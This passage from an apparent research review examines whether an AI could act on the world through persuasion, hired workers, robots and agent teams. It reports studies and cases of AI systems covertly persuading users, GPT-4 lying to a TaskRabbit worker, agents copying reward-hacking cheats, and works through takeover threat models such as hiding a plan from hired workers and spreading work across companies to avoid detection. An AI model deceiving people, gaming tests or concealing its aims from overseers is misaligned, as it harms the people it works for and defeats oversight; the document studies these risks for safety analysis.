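More requests would barely help, because nearly everyone still refusing would never agree. In practice, repeated requests might also annoy people or make them suspicious.

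Changes in opinion could build up even though they fade. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of any change survives to the next month. The total would level off at

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

just after each conversation, and about 7 points just before the next. It could go higher if some of the change lasts longer than this, or lower if people tire of the argument.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated persuasion directly. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them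 had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The quiet persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by about 21. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the quiet persuasion was building up.

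One reason was that 40% of the people with the persuasive version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics about the economy. But this explains only part of the difference. If those people didn't change at all, the others moved by an average of 0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

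This is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot could easily change a population's views without anyone noticing. It is weaker evidence about the bridge AI, which has good reason to discuss the bridge openly with the inspector. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on more open contact, from 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI in four waves. But none of these experiments gave an AI months to get one chosen person to do something that required a serious sacrifice, so we don't yet know whether an AI could do this reliably. An AI can also pay people or give them instructions, which may work better than argument.

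### Showing people the manipulation

People may resist manipulation better if they can see it happening. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on subjects such as managing money. The AI secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, about half of the participants began to see labels on its manipulative messages. They could open a label to see the manipulative phrase, how it might influence them and what the AI was trying to achieve.

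On a scale of 0 to 100, people without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with them moved 3.3 points, 78% less. Some of this movement may not have been due to the AI, because people chose from topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same topic again. The 12-point difference between the groups is still sound, because both groups chose their topics in the same way.

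Individuals varied much more than these averages suggest. Among people without labels, the standard deviation of the change in belief was 25 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 27% of these people moved away from the belief the AI was promoting. Part of this spread comes from inconsistency in how people use a rating scale, but it is another sign that an AI can shift a group's average belief without being able to control what each member believes.

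The labels worked without telling people how to respond. Even with the labels, people went along with the AI in about 40% of their messages, and they questioned what it said about six times as often as they questioned its motives. The experiment covered a single session, so it doesn't show whether people would start to ignore them after a few weeks.

A bigger problem is that the labels came from the AI itself, which had to choose its tactic and write it down before each reply. When Smith and colleagues had a separate language model look for manipulation using only the conversation, it agreed with human judges little more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. Labels like these could therefore help a county that runs its own AI and can read its plans, but they wouldn't yet protect an inspector from somebody else's AI, or from one that left the manipulation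 out of its written plan.

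## Hiring and managing people

The bridge AI can get the bridge's bearings replaced by paying a contractor, without convincing anyone that the bridge matters. A contractor may do the job for $40,000 even if they have no opinion about the bridge or would rather the road stayed closed. Payment also gives the contractor a reason to keep working until the last installment, while the effects of a persuasive conversation fade within months.

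Hiring also makes each refusal matter less, because the AI can ask another contractor. Employees need even less persuading, since they have already agreed to follow reasonable instructions.

Money doesn't help with every step. The county can pay for the inspector's time, but an AI that paid for the inspector's approval would be committing bribery. Hiring is therefore most useful for plans that consist of ordinary work and least useful for plans that depend on particular officials.

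### People as an AI's hands

Kaufman (2026), in *Teleoperated Humans*, thinks that in the next few years AI is more likely to act in the physical world by giving people instructions than by using robots. Kaufman calls this "teleoperating" people, by analogy with controlling a machine from a distance. The AI supplies the knowledge and strategy, while the person supplies physical labor and often legal standing, such as the right to open an account. Many things that are hard for robots are easy for people, and a person can also get around legal and social limits on what an AI may do.

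Drivers already work this way when they use GPS. The navigation software uses map and traffic data to pick the route, while the driver steers and watches for cyclists.

Kaufman's other example is getting an app he had written into Apple's Mac App Store. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to walk him through the process. The AI worked out the tasks, adapted the app to the store's restrictions and built it. It left Kaufman to record a demonstration video that involved whistling, register as a developer and clean up the app's description. Much of the time he clicked where the AI told him to, paying just enough attention to avoid doing "anything dumb". Apple accepted the app in the first round, which Kaufman says he couldn't have achieved alone. He expects people to pay even less attention as the systems improve.

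Novices directed by an AI are best suited to jobs where the movements are fairly simple, timing isn't critical and employers pay mainly for knowledge and judgement. For example, a novice wearing glasses with a camera could show the AI a fuse box and follow its instructions. Kaufman expects heating and air-conditioning technicians to come first, because they typically don't need a licence, then electricians, who do need one, and much later surgeons, who also work in real time with lives at stake. Novices could do 90% of a job while some of the former professionals did the rest.

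Kaufman's list of suitable jobs includes inspectors, which should worry the county. If the bridge inspector looked only where an AI told them to, their signature on the report would still be legally valid, but the inspection would no longer be an independent check on the plan.

Kaufman thinks teleoperation would be productive but mostly bad, mainly because it would speed up the process by which advances in AI lead to further advances. Society would then have less time to prepare, and companies would be more likely to roll out immature technology widely. He thinks the possible results include human extinction.

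Both of his examples leave out the main difficulty of managing people, which is that they may not care about the result. Kaufman wanted his app in the store, and drivers want to reach their destinations, so they have good reason to follow the instructions well. Someone paid by the hour to wire a stranger's house has less reason to care whether the lights work.

### From TaskRabbit to RentAHuman

The idea of an AI hiring a person became widely known in March 2023, when OpenAI described a safety test of its model GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The model came up with this lie itself, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, operated the website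 for it and prompted it to reason in writing. Because of this help, the test was very weak evidence that a model could organize a job, though it was early evidence that one could deceive a worker.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, advertises that AI agents can hire people through it. A customer describes the task, the place and the proof required, then chooses somebody nearby or lets an AI agent choose. The money stays in escrow until the customer checks the proof and approves the work. The site lists more than 787,000 profiles, which give locations in over 100 countries.

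There seems to be far less work than this number suggests. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), a report in El País, cites a study by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that covered 779 listings, or about one for every thousand profiles. Of these, 676 were labelled as posted by a human, 72 by an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Nobody can verify the labels from public data. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that most listings come from humans who run or use agents, so some of the 676 may also involve an AI.

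One person earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The artist Peter Weiler had offered the money to try out the site. Another listing paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto City Hall for ten minutes and recording a video. It gave no reason, but somebody did it. These jobs show that some people will do harmless errands for a stranger without an explanation. However, both jobs were short and easy to prove with a photograph or a video, while most of the work on a bridge takes longer and is harder to prove that way.

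### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a harder test because its AI has had to manage the same people for months. The start-up Andon Labs had already put AI agents in charge of vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines and more than $14,000 in total sales. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease on the shop at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told an agent called Luna to turn a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, found painters and contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed the applicants.

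The shop opened in April 2026, and Luna soon had trouble with staff schedules and kept ordering candles. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Luna also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then mistook them for stock and put them on sale. Luna paid two women $2 an hour less than the one man and explained that he had more retail experience.

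In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under Luna's own handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but it didn't act on the employee's contract.

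Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, emphasizes that Luna recommended dismissal only after this request, and that people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna said that a conversation with a person would be the best way to deliver the news.

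Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, citing Time magazine, reports that human managers intervene only if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. Forgiving lateness is neither illegal nor unethical, so the company helped more here than its rule suggests. Its question also hinted at an answer. Andon Labs later replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. A manager also has to notice when a decision is needed, which Luna did only with help.

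Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, thinks a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. He worries more about later models than about Luna, because he sees developers training them to be "more ruthless". One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and that Luna was "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews reports that other employees called working under Luna "nauseating" and "disgusting".

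The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, and Petersson blames Luna's leniency and poor business sense. The loss by itself is weak evidence of bad management, because many new shops lose money at first and four months of rent would come to $30,000 if Luna paid it from that budget. Andon Market is stronger evidence that an AI can recruit staff than that it can keep them working well for months.

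### Hidden effort, hidden information

An AI that hires people faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The principal (here, the AI) wants something done and hires an agent (the worker), who has their own aims and knows things the principal doesn't.

Suppose the bridge AI hires a painter to protect the new bearings from rust. Careful work has a 90% chance of lasting the winter and careless work has a 50% chance, but being careful costs the painter effort worth $100. The AI can't see how carefully the painter works, so it offers a bonus of b dollars if the paint is still sound in spring. If the painter cares only about money and effort, careful work is worth it when

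0.9b − 100 ≥ 0.5b

or when the bonus is at least $250. The AI will then pay an average of 0.9 × 250 = $225 to get $100 worth of effort. If it could watch the work, it could simply pay $100 extra for care, so a reliable way of watching is worth up to $125. The AI might recover some of the bonus by lowering the painter's basic fee, but many painters would refuse a job whose pay depended so heavily on the weather.

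The lateness at Andon Market was visible, but Luna didn't remember to apply a consequence. Dismissal was the main threat available, because the employees have guaranteed pay and Andon Labs is their legal employer, but Luna had forgotten the rule behind it.

Workers also know more than the AI about their own skill and reliability. When Luna was replacing the dismissed employee, its preferred candidate missed the first interview, which was a useful clue about reliability. Luna recommended hiring them anyway, and *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Andon Labs thought it had been too quick. A better manager could have asked for references or offered a trial week. An AI can phone a hundred former employers in an afternoon, though they may have reasons to avoid criticizing the worker.

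Some workers don't do as they're told. Before the dismissal, the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, and the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee said they were going out when nobody else was there to look after the shop, and Luna had to write "STOP". Suppliers can be just as difficult. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from 13 days after opening, mentions "vendors who ghost me".

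Refusal can also protect the public. For example, licensing is meant to ensure that electricians refuse to connect unsafe cables. Andon Labs' arrangement makes such refusals easier, because Luna alone can't stop the wages of a worker who disobeys. The company promises that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but adds "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

Workers also tell outsiders about their employer. At a Stockholm café that Andon Labs has put an AI called Mona in charge of, the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers can see the strange things Mona has ordered. The Andon Market employee described his boss to a reporter who walked in. An AI that wants to run a good café can learn from such publicity, but if an AI wanted to keep its purpose secret, any person it hired could reveal it. Copies of the AI might reveal less if they were loyal to it.

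### Ten people in a row

Suppose reopening the bridge takes ten people in sequence, such as a surveyor, an engineer and a crane driver. Each does what the AI intended 90% of the time, and one failure spoils the result. If the failures are independent, the whole chain works with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If the AI checks each step and can have it redone once, a step fails only when both attempts fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the chain works with probability

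0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Checking work can save more money than it costs. If each job costs $100 and each check $30, ten unchecked jobs cost $1,000. Ten checked jobs cost about $1,400, including redoing one job on average. The AI spends about $2,900 per success without checks and $1,550 with them.

The 90% figure holds only if checks catch every failure. If they catch only 80% of failures, each step works 97.2% of the time and the whole chain about 75% of the time. The second attempt may also fail for the same reason as the first. If the AI sent the wrong drawing, a second welder will follow it too. Some steps, such as drilling a hole, can't be undone and so allow no second attempt.

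Checks also make a plan more visible. The AI has to ask for photographs, send somebody to the site or question the worker, which creates records and reveals the AI's priorities. Suppose each person involved has a 2% chance of mentioning something odd to an outsider. With ten workers, the chance that at least one will is about 18%. If the AI hires ten more people to do the checking, it rises to about 33%. Such conversations wouldn't threaten the county's bridge project, but an AI with something to hide would have to choose between a reliable plan that more people know about and a quieter one that would probably fail.

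### Knowledge on the spot

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to doubt that one planner could direct a whole society, even with obedient workers. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that an economy depends heavily on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipping agent knows which vessel has half its hold empty this week, but by the time a central office has gathered such facts, they are out of date. Prices let people coordinate without a central office gathering these facts. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why.

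Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs for its café, which had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches.

But anyone could have written "no stove" in Mona's notes, so a better memory might fix this mistake. The same is true of Luna's lost handbook. These failures are weak evidence that an AI will never be able to acquire local knowledge.

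In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI may weaken Hayek's case. AI can turn knowledge that was once only in workers' heads into records that a company can own and move, and it can process much more knowledge in one place. They expect this to favour more centralized decisions and ownership. Kaufman's camera glasses would add to this effect, since the AI would learn something from every repair about fuse boxes that only the electrician used to know.

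Cameras are less useful for finding out what people want to hide. A contractor who would replace the bearings for $30,000 has no reason to tell that to an AI with a budget of $40,000. But the AI can get three contractors to bid against each other, which is the kind of market process Hayek defended. Contractors and officials will also have their own AI systems, which may make them harder to predict just as the planner gets better at predicting.

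Hayek's argument therefore counts more against an AI that tries to run a society by giving everyone orders than against one that buys what it needs, because the latter can use prices too. If crane hire costs twice as much in June as in May, the bridge AI can infer that June is busy without knowing anything about the other customers.

### Would the workers notice?

In some accounts of AI takeover, each worker carries out one harmless piece of a harmful plan. The person who walked in circles in Porto evidently didn't need to know why, and Kaufman expects people who follow an AI's instructions to stop thinking about what they're told to do. Workers can also contribute to a huge project without knowing its purpose, as they did at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. Tens of thousands of people worked on enriching uranium there, and most of them learned what it was for only when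 the US government announced the atomic bomb.

But Oak Ridge had the support of a government at war, with guards, censors and managers who knew the purpose. Secrecy also made the work worse. In *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group doing calculations for the bomb had finished three problems in nine months. Once he was allowed to tell them what the calculations were for, they finished nine in three months, partly by inventing better methods. Mona's baristas could correct the egg order because they knew they were working in a café. Workers who don't know what a task is for can't tell the AI when its instructions won't achieve that purpose, so each would probably succeed less than 90% of the time.

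A company outside the plan may also see more of it than any worker does. RentAHuman can compare all of a customer's listings, a bank can see who pays whom, and Andon Labs reads Luna's messages. These companies will notice the plan only if they check, and an AI could make that harder by spreading its work across several of them. But the separate pieces of work still have to be combined somewhere, and the people there have the best chance of recognizing the plan.

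A harmless experiment could measure that chance. An AI could hire ten people to prepare a surprise street party, telling each only about the chairs, the permit or the cake. After each task, researchers could ask the workers what they thought the task was for. They could then vary how much the AI explained and compare how many workers guessed the purpose with how many did their jobs properly.

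## Working through robots and other AI agents

An AI that acted through machines instead of hired people would not have to persuade or pay anyone, and fewer people could reveal its plans. Accounts in which an AI steers events through robots or copies of itself assume that these machines can do the work and will act toward its goals. In 2026, robots can do many single tasks in unfamiliar places, though not reliably. Teams of AI agents also fail in ways that the same agents usually avoid when working alone.

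### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose the bridge AI uses a two-armed robot on site to clear away the tools around a new bearing. Advanced systems usually divide such a job between two models. A planner, typically a language model, breaks the job into steps such as "pick up the wrench". A policy then turns each step and the camera images into joint movements.

One reason for this division is speed. In *MESA* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, the language model GPT-6.1-Sol controlled two arms directly, and its thinking took about 13 times as long as the arms' movements. A robot with that delay can sort tools but is too slow to catch a falling one.

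The usual policy is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers take a model trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on recordings of robots at work. According to Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, the main weakness of VLAs is that they can't perform physical skills missing from those recordings. A VLA can follow "move coke can to Taylor Swift" because it recognizes the singer and has learned to move objects, but it can't untie a shoelace if it wasn't trained to. *MotorMind* (2026) avoids robot data by having a general model choose from a list of basic movements.

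Ye and colleagues' own system is DreamZero, which, as mentioned earlier, generates future observations and actions together. They call it a world-action model. It starts from a model trained on internet video, which shows far more kinds of movement than robot recordings do. Its prediction has two factors:

p(video, actions | history, instruction) = p(video | history, instruction) × p(actions | history, video)

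The first factor predicts what the cameras will show as the robot carries out the instruction. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the joint movements from that video. DreamZero plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, then replaces the predicted frames with what the cameras recorded, so that errors in the video don't build up. A simple version took 5.7 seconds to compute each 1.6-second stretch, and Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds. Most of the remaining failures began with a bad video prediction, which the robot then followed closely.

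*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes other ways to combine the two kinds of prediction. For example, engineers can train the video model and the action model separately, so that the video model can learn from ordinary video. The company Physical Intelligence built π0.7, in which a small world model produces pictures of intermediate goals for the policy to aim at.

### Success on unfamiliar tasks

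Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero on ten tasks that its robot data didn't include, such as ironing, with new objects in new places. On average it got 39.5% of the way through, compared with 16.3% for VLAs with much more robot training. These scores include partial credit, which makes robots look more useful than they are. On a one-armed robot, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%). The two VLAs finished 5 and 3, and often earned partial credit by reaching for an object and trying to grasp it, whatever the instruction was.

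Later systems seem better. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports the first signs that a model can recombine skills from different tasks to solve new ones. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well the first time they controlled that robot remotely to do the task.

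In September 2026 the company Figure showed its Helix 2.5 model tidying rooms, making beds and folding towels in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Figure新模型来了* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi, says training on a large new dataset raised the model's success rate in unfamiliar settings from 9% to 56%. In one video the robot missed an object, changed its angle and tried again. Folding four towels took more than five minutes. A month later, in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), Dream Labs offered a world-action model for two-armed robots it has never controlled, with prices starting at $3 an hour.

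Companies reported these results themselves, on tasks they chose, and researchers' tests have been harsher. When *MESA* moved three VLAs trained on real robots into its simulator without further training, each completed less than 2% of the intermediate steps. The simulator differs from reality, so this result doesn't predict how the models would do in a real kitchen, but it shows how much they depend on familiar conditions. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) compared 12 VLAs and found that larger ones weren't consistently better without task-specific training. More varied data, as in Figure's case, may help more than size alone.

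### Language models that run or program robots

Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shop, tested the planner separately. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models controlled a robot on practical tasks that didn't depend on a VLA's skill at movement. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble planning several steps through space and understanding social situations. Extra training for reasoning about the physical world didn't raise their scores. These results are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the latest models.

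Progress has been much faster in writing software for robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers with no expertise in robotics split into two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the task alone, because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human help beyond plugging in a laptop and approving its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

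| | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | under 10 minutes |

However, Opus 4.7 didn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control. People steering the dog by hand could bring the ball back after some practice, because they saw it drift and corrected their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues expect that current models could too, with more time and better tools.

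### How many robots there are

Factories have about 5 million industrial robots and installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Companies also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

Humanoid robots are much rarer, and nobody has an exact count. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 shipments worldwide, and a Chinese industry group's figure of 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (Gasgoo, 2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites the highest estimate. Even the lowest figure is above the roughly 16,000 that *How Fast Could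 Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates for all of 2025.

Most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, according to Denain and Rivière. The largest maker, AgiBot, has more than 300 robots performing and giving tours at a Chinese theme park and 100 guiding shoppers in Asda stores. Some of its wheeled robots check tablet computers on a production line in Nanchang.

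### Tasks, factories and self-sufficiency

Accounts of AI takeover often conflate three things robots might need to do. The first is to perform some physical tasks, such as photographing a bearing or carrying a box, which they can already do. The second is to run a factory. The third and most demanding is to achieve industrial self-sufficiency, which means supplying power, making chips and doing repairs without people.

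A factory needs robots that keep working at speed for months. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says that humanoids still have to match ordinary automation on cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs. Small differences in reliability can change how many people a factory needs. Suppose 1,000 robots each do 100 operations an hour, and a person takes three minutes to sort out each failure. If 99% of operations succeed, there are 1,000 failures an hour, enough to occupy 50 people. If 99.99% succeed, there are 10 failures an hour, which take up half of one person's time. A customer of Physical Intelligence says that newer models have made work less tiring for its "remote intervention team", so the customer's robots still need human help.

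Self-sufficiency is much harder, because the robots would also have to repair power lines, mine and refine metals, make chips and replace one another. Suppose 5% of an AI's chips fail each year and nobody can make new ones. After ten years about 60% would be left, though a power failure would probably stop the AI long before then. If robots last three years, a world that makes 500,000 a year can never have more than 1.5 million working at once, compared with the billions of people who do physical work today.

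An account must assume that the AI is self-sufficient if the AI keeps pursuing its goal without people, for instance after killing them. The bridge AI doesn't need to be self-sufficient, and neither does an AI that controls a government or a company whose staff keep the power stations running. An AI could also cause a disaster without being able to survive it. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner without any plan for its own future, and an AI that plans only a short way ahead might not care that the power would fail next month. But an AI that plans far ahead would have good reason to keep people alive and working until machines could replace them. The lack of self-sufficient robots is therefore better evidence about when such an AI would act against people than about whether it ever would.

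### How fast robot numbers could grow

*The Industrial Explosion*, published in 2025 by the research organization Forethought, argues that this obstacle might not last long. It describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then directs robots in fully autonomous factories, and finally uses nanotechnology, or very small machines. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. The paper tentatively estimates that with today's physical technology but abundant AI labour, robots that build robots could double in number in about a year.

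A stock of 5 million robots would grow to about 16 million in a decade if it doubled every six years, and to about 5 billion if it doubled every year.

Growth could also speed up as robot technology improves. Forethought thinks that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take half a year each, the three after that a quarter of a year each, and so on:

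3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

Mathematically, the number of robots becomes infinite within six years, so physical limits would have to slow the growth before then. Forethought thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, but it expects physical growth to start later and be slower than the growth in AI's abilities. *The Industrial Explosion* gives three reasons: thinking is easier to automate than physical work, robot technology improves more slowly than AI, and building a robot takes longer than improving software.

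Denain and Rivière look at factories and parts instead. They suppose that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, so that money is no longer a constraint, and ask how many robots the world could be making by the end of 2030.

| | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
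| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went into robots. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful. New factories take at least 6 to 9 months to build in China, and more than two years in most Western countries. During the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, sudden demand typically raised yearly growth in production by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

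Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots, so their figures don't refute Forethought. But the figures suggest that the first years would be spent making gears and buildings, however intelligent the AI was. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* adds that energy limits how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. If building a factory and its panels takes as much energy as the panels produce in a year, the factory would need at least a year to build a copy from its own power. Existing power stations could speed up the early copies, but they couldn't do the same for billions of copies.

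AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out that AI is already far cheaper than people at tasks it can do, such as transcription. Cheap AI would help to design better gears, but people or machines would still have to make them. The biggest uncertainty in Forethought's one-year estimate is when the year would start. The estimate applies only once robots can build robots, and a robot that fails at 44% of its tasks in unfamiliar homes is a long way from that.

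### Agents that copy a cheat

An AI running thousands of robots would probably leave much of their supervision to other AI agents, perhaps copies of itself. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing special code just to pass the test.

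Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code and whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Seeing a cheat can lead other agents to cheat even when a reviewer has rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, and that the code also shows them how to pass a test they would otherwise fail.

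Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem nobody in the networks cheated, so cheating doesn't always persist.

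These experiments covered one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. But a large organization wouldn't need anyone to plant it. If each of 20 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating on such a test, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%

Suppose the bridge AI has a thousand agents checking photographs of welds, and its software accepts any report with every box ticked. About 70 of the agents would cheat before any had seen another do it. One agent that ticks the boxes without looking could teach the others to do the same, and the AI would then believe that every weld was sound.

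### Agents that leave the problem to others

Agents can also fail a coordinator by doing exactly what it asked. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, both had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the task if missed. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

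Both goals together were impossible. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each discharge, that costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams gave up more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Greater capability therefore didn't reliably make teams better or worse.

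Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss patients, or try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

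Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, the combination brought teams back to the level of single agents.

Diffusion of responsibility would both help and hinder an AI with a harmful plan. Agents that ignore harm outside their own subtask are less likely to object to the plan, but they are also less likely to point out that it won't work. If one agent measures the bridge and another orders bearings, neither might check that the bearings fit.

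### Would copies stay loyal?

An AI's copies may not share its goals, although many accounts assume they would. Copies have the same network, but they receive different instructions and see different things, and Vaid's results show how much one accepted cheat can change what the same model does. Even goals of the same form can conflict. Two copies that each want to finish their own county's bridge will compete for the same crane, unless each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, as Meulemans and colleagues' agents do.

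Better copies might still cooperate well. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how models rank may depend on the setting.

Unlike a human manager, a coordinator can also test a copy of an agent in a thousand simulations before giving it a job, read its full record of work, and replace it with a fresh copy at any time. Replacing the agent seems to help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% did, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. Warnings also helped. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning,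 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings helped less when the record labeled the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of those agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the record didn't label the cheat.

But an agent that reports a faulty test is following its instructions, and it might also report a coordinator that breaks them. An AI with a harmful plan would need copies that are loyal to the plan instead, and neither set of experiments tested for that. Copies that refuse a task are also harder to replace than contractors, because other copies with the same information will probably refuse too.

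## Keeping events on course when the world is hard to predict

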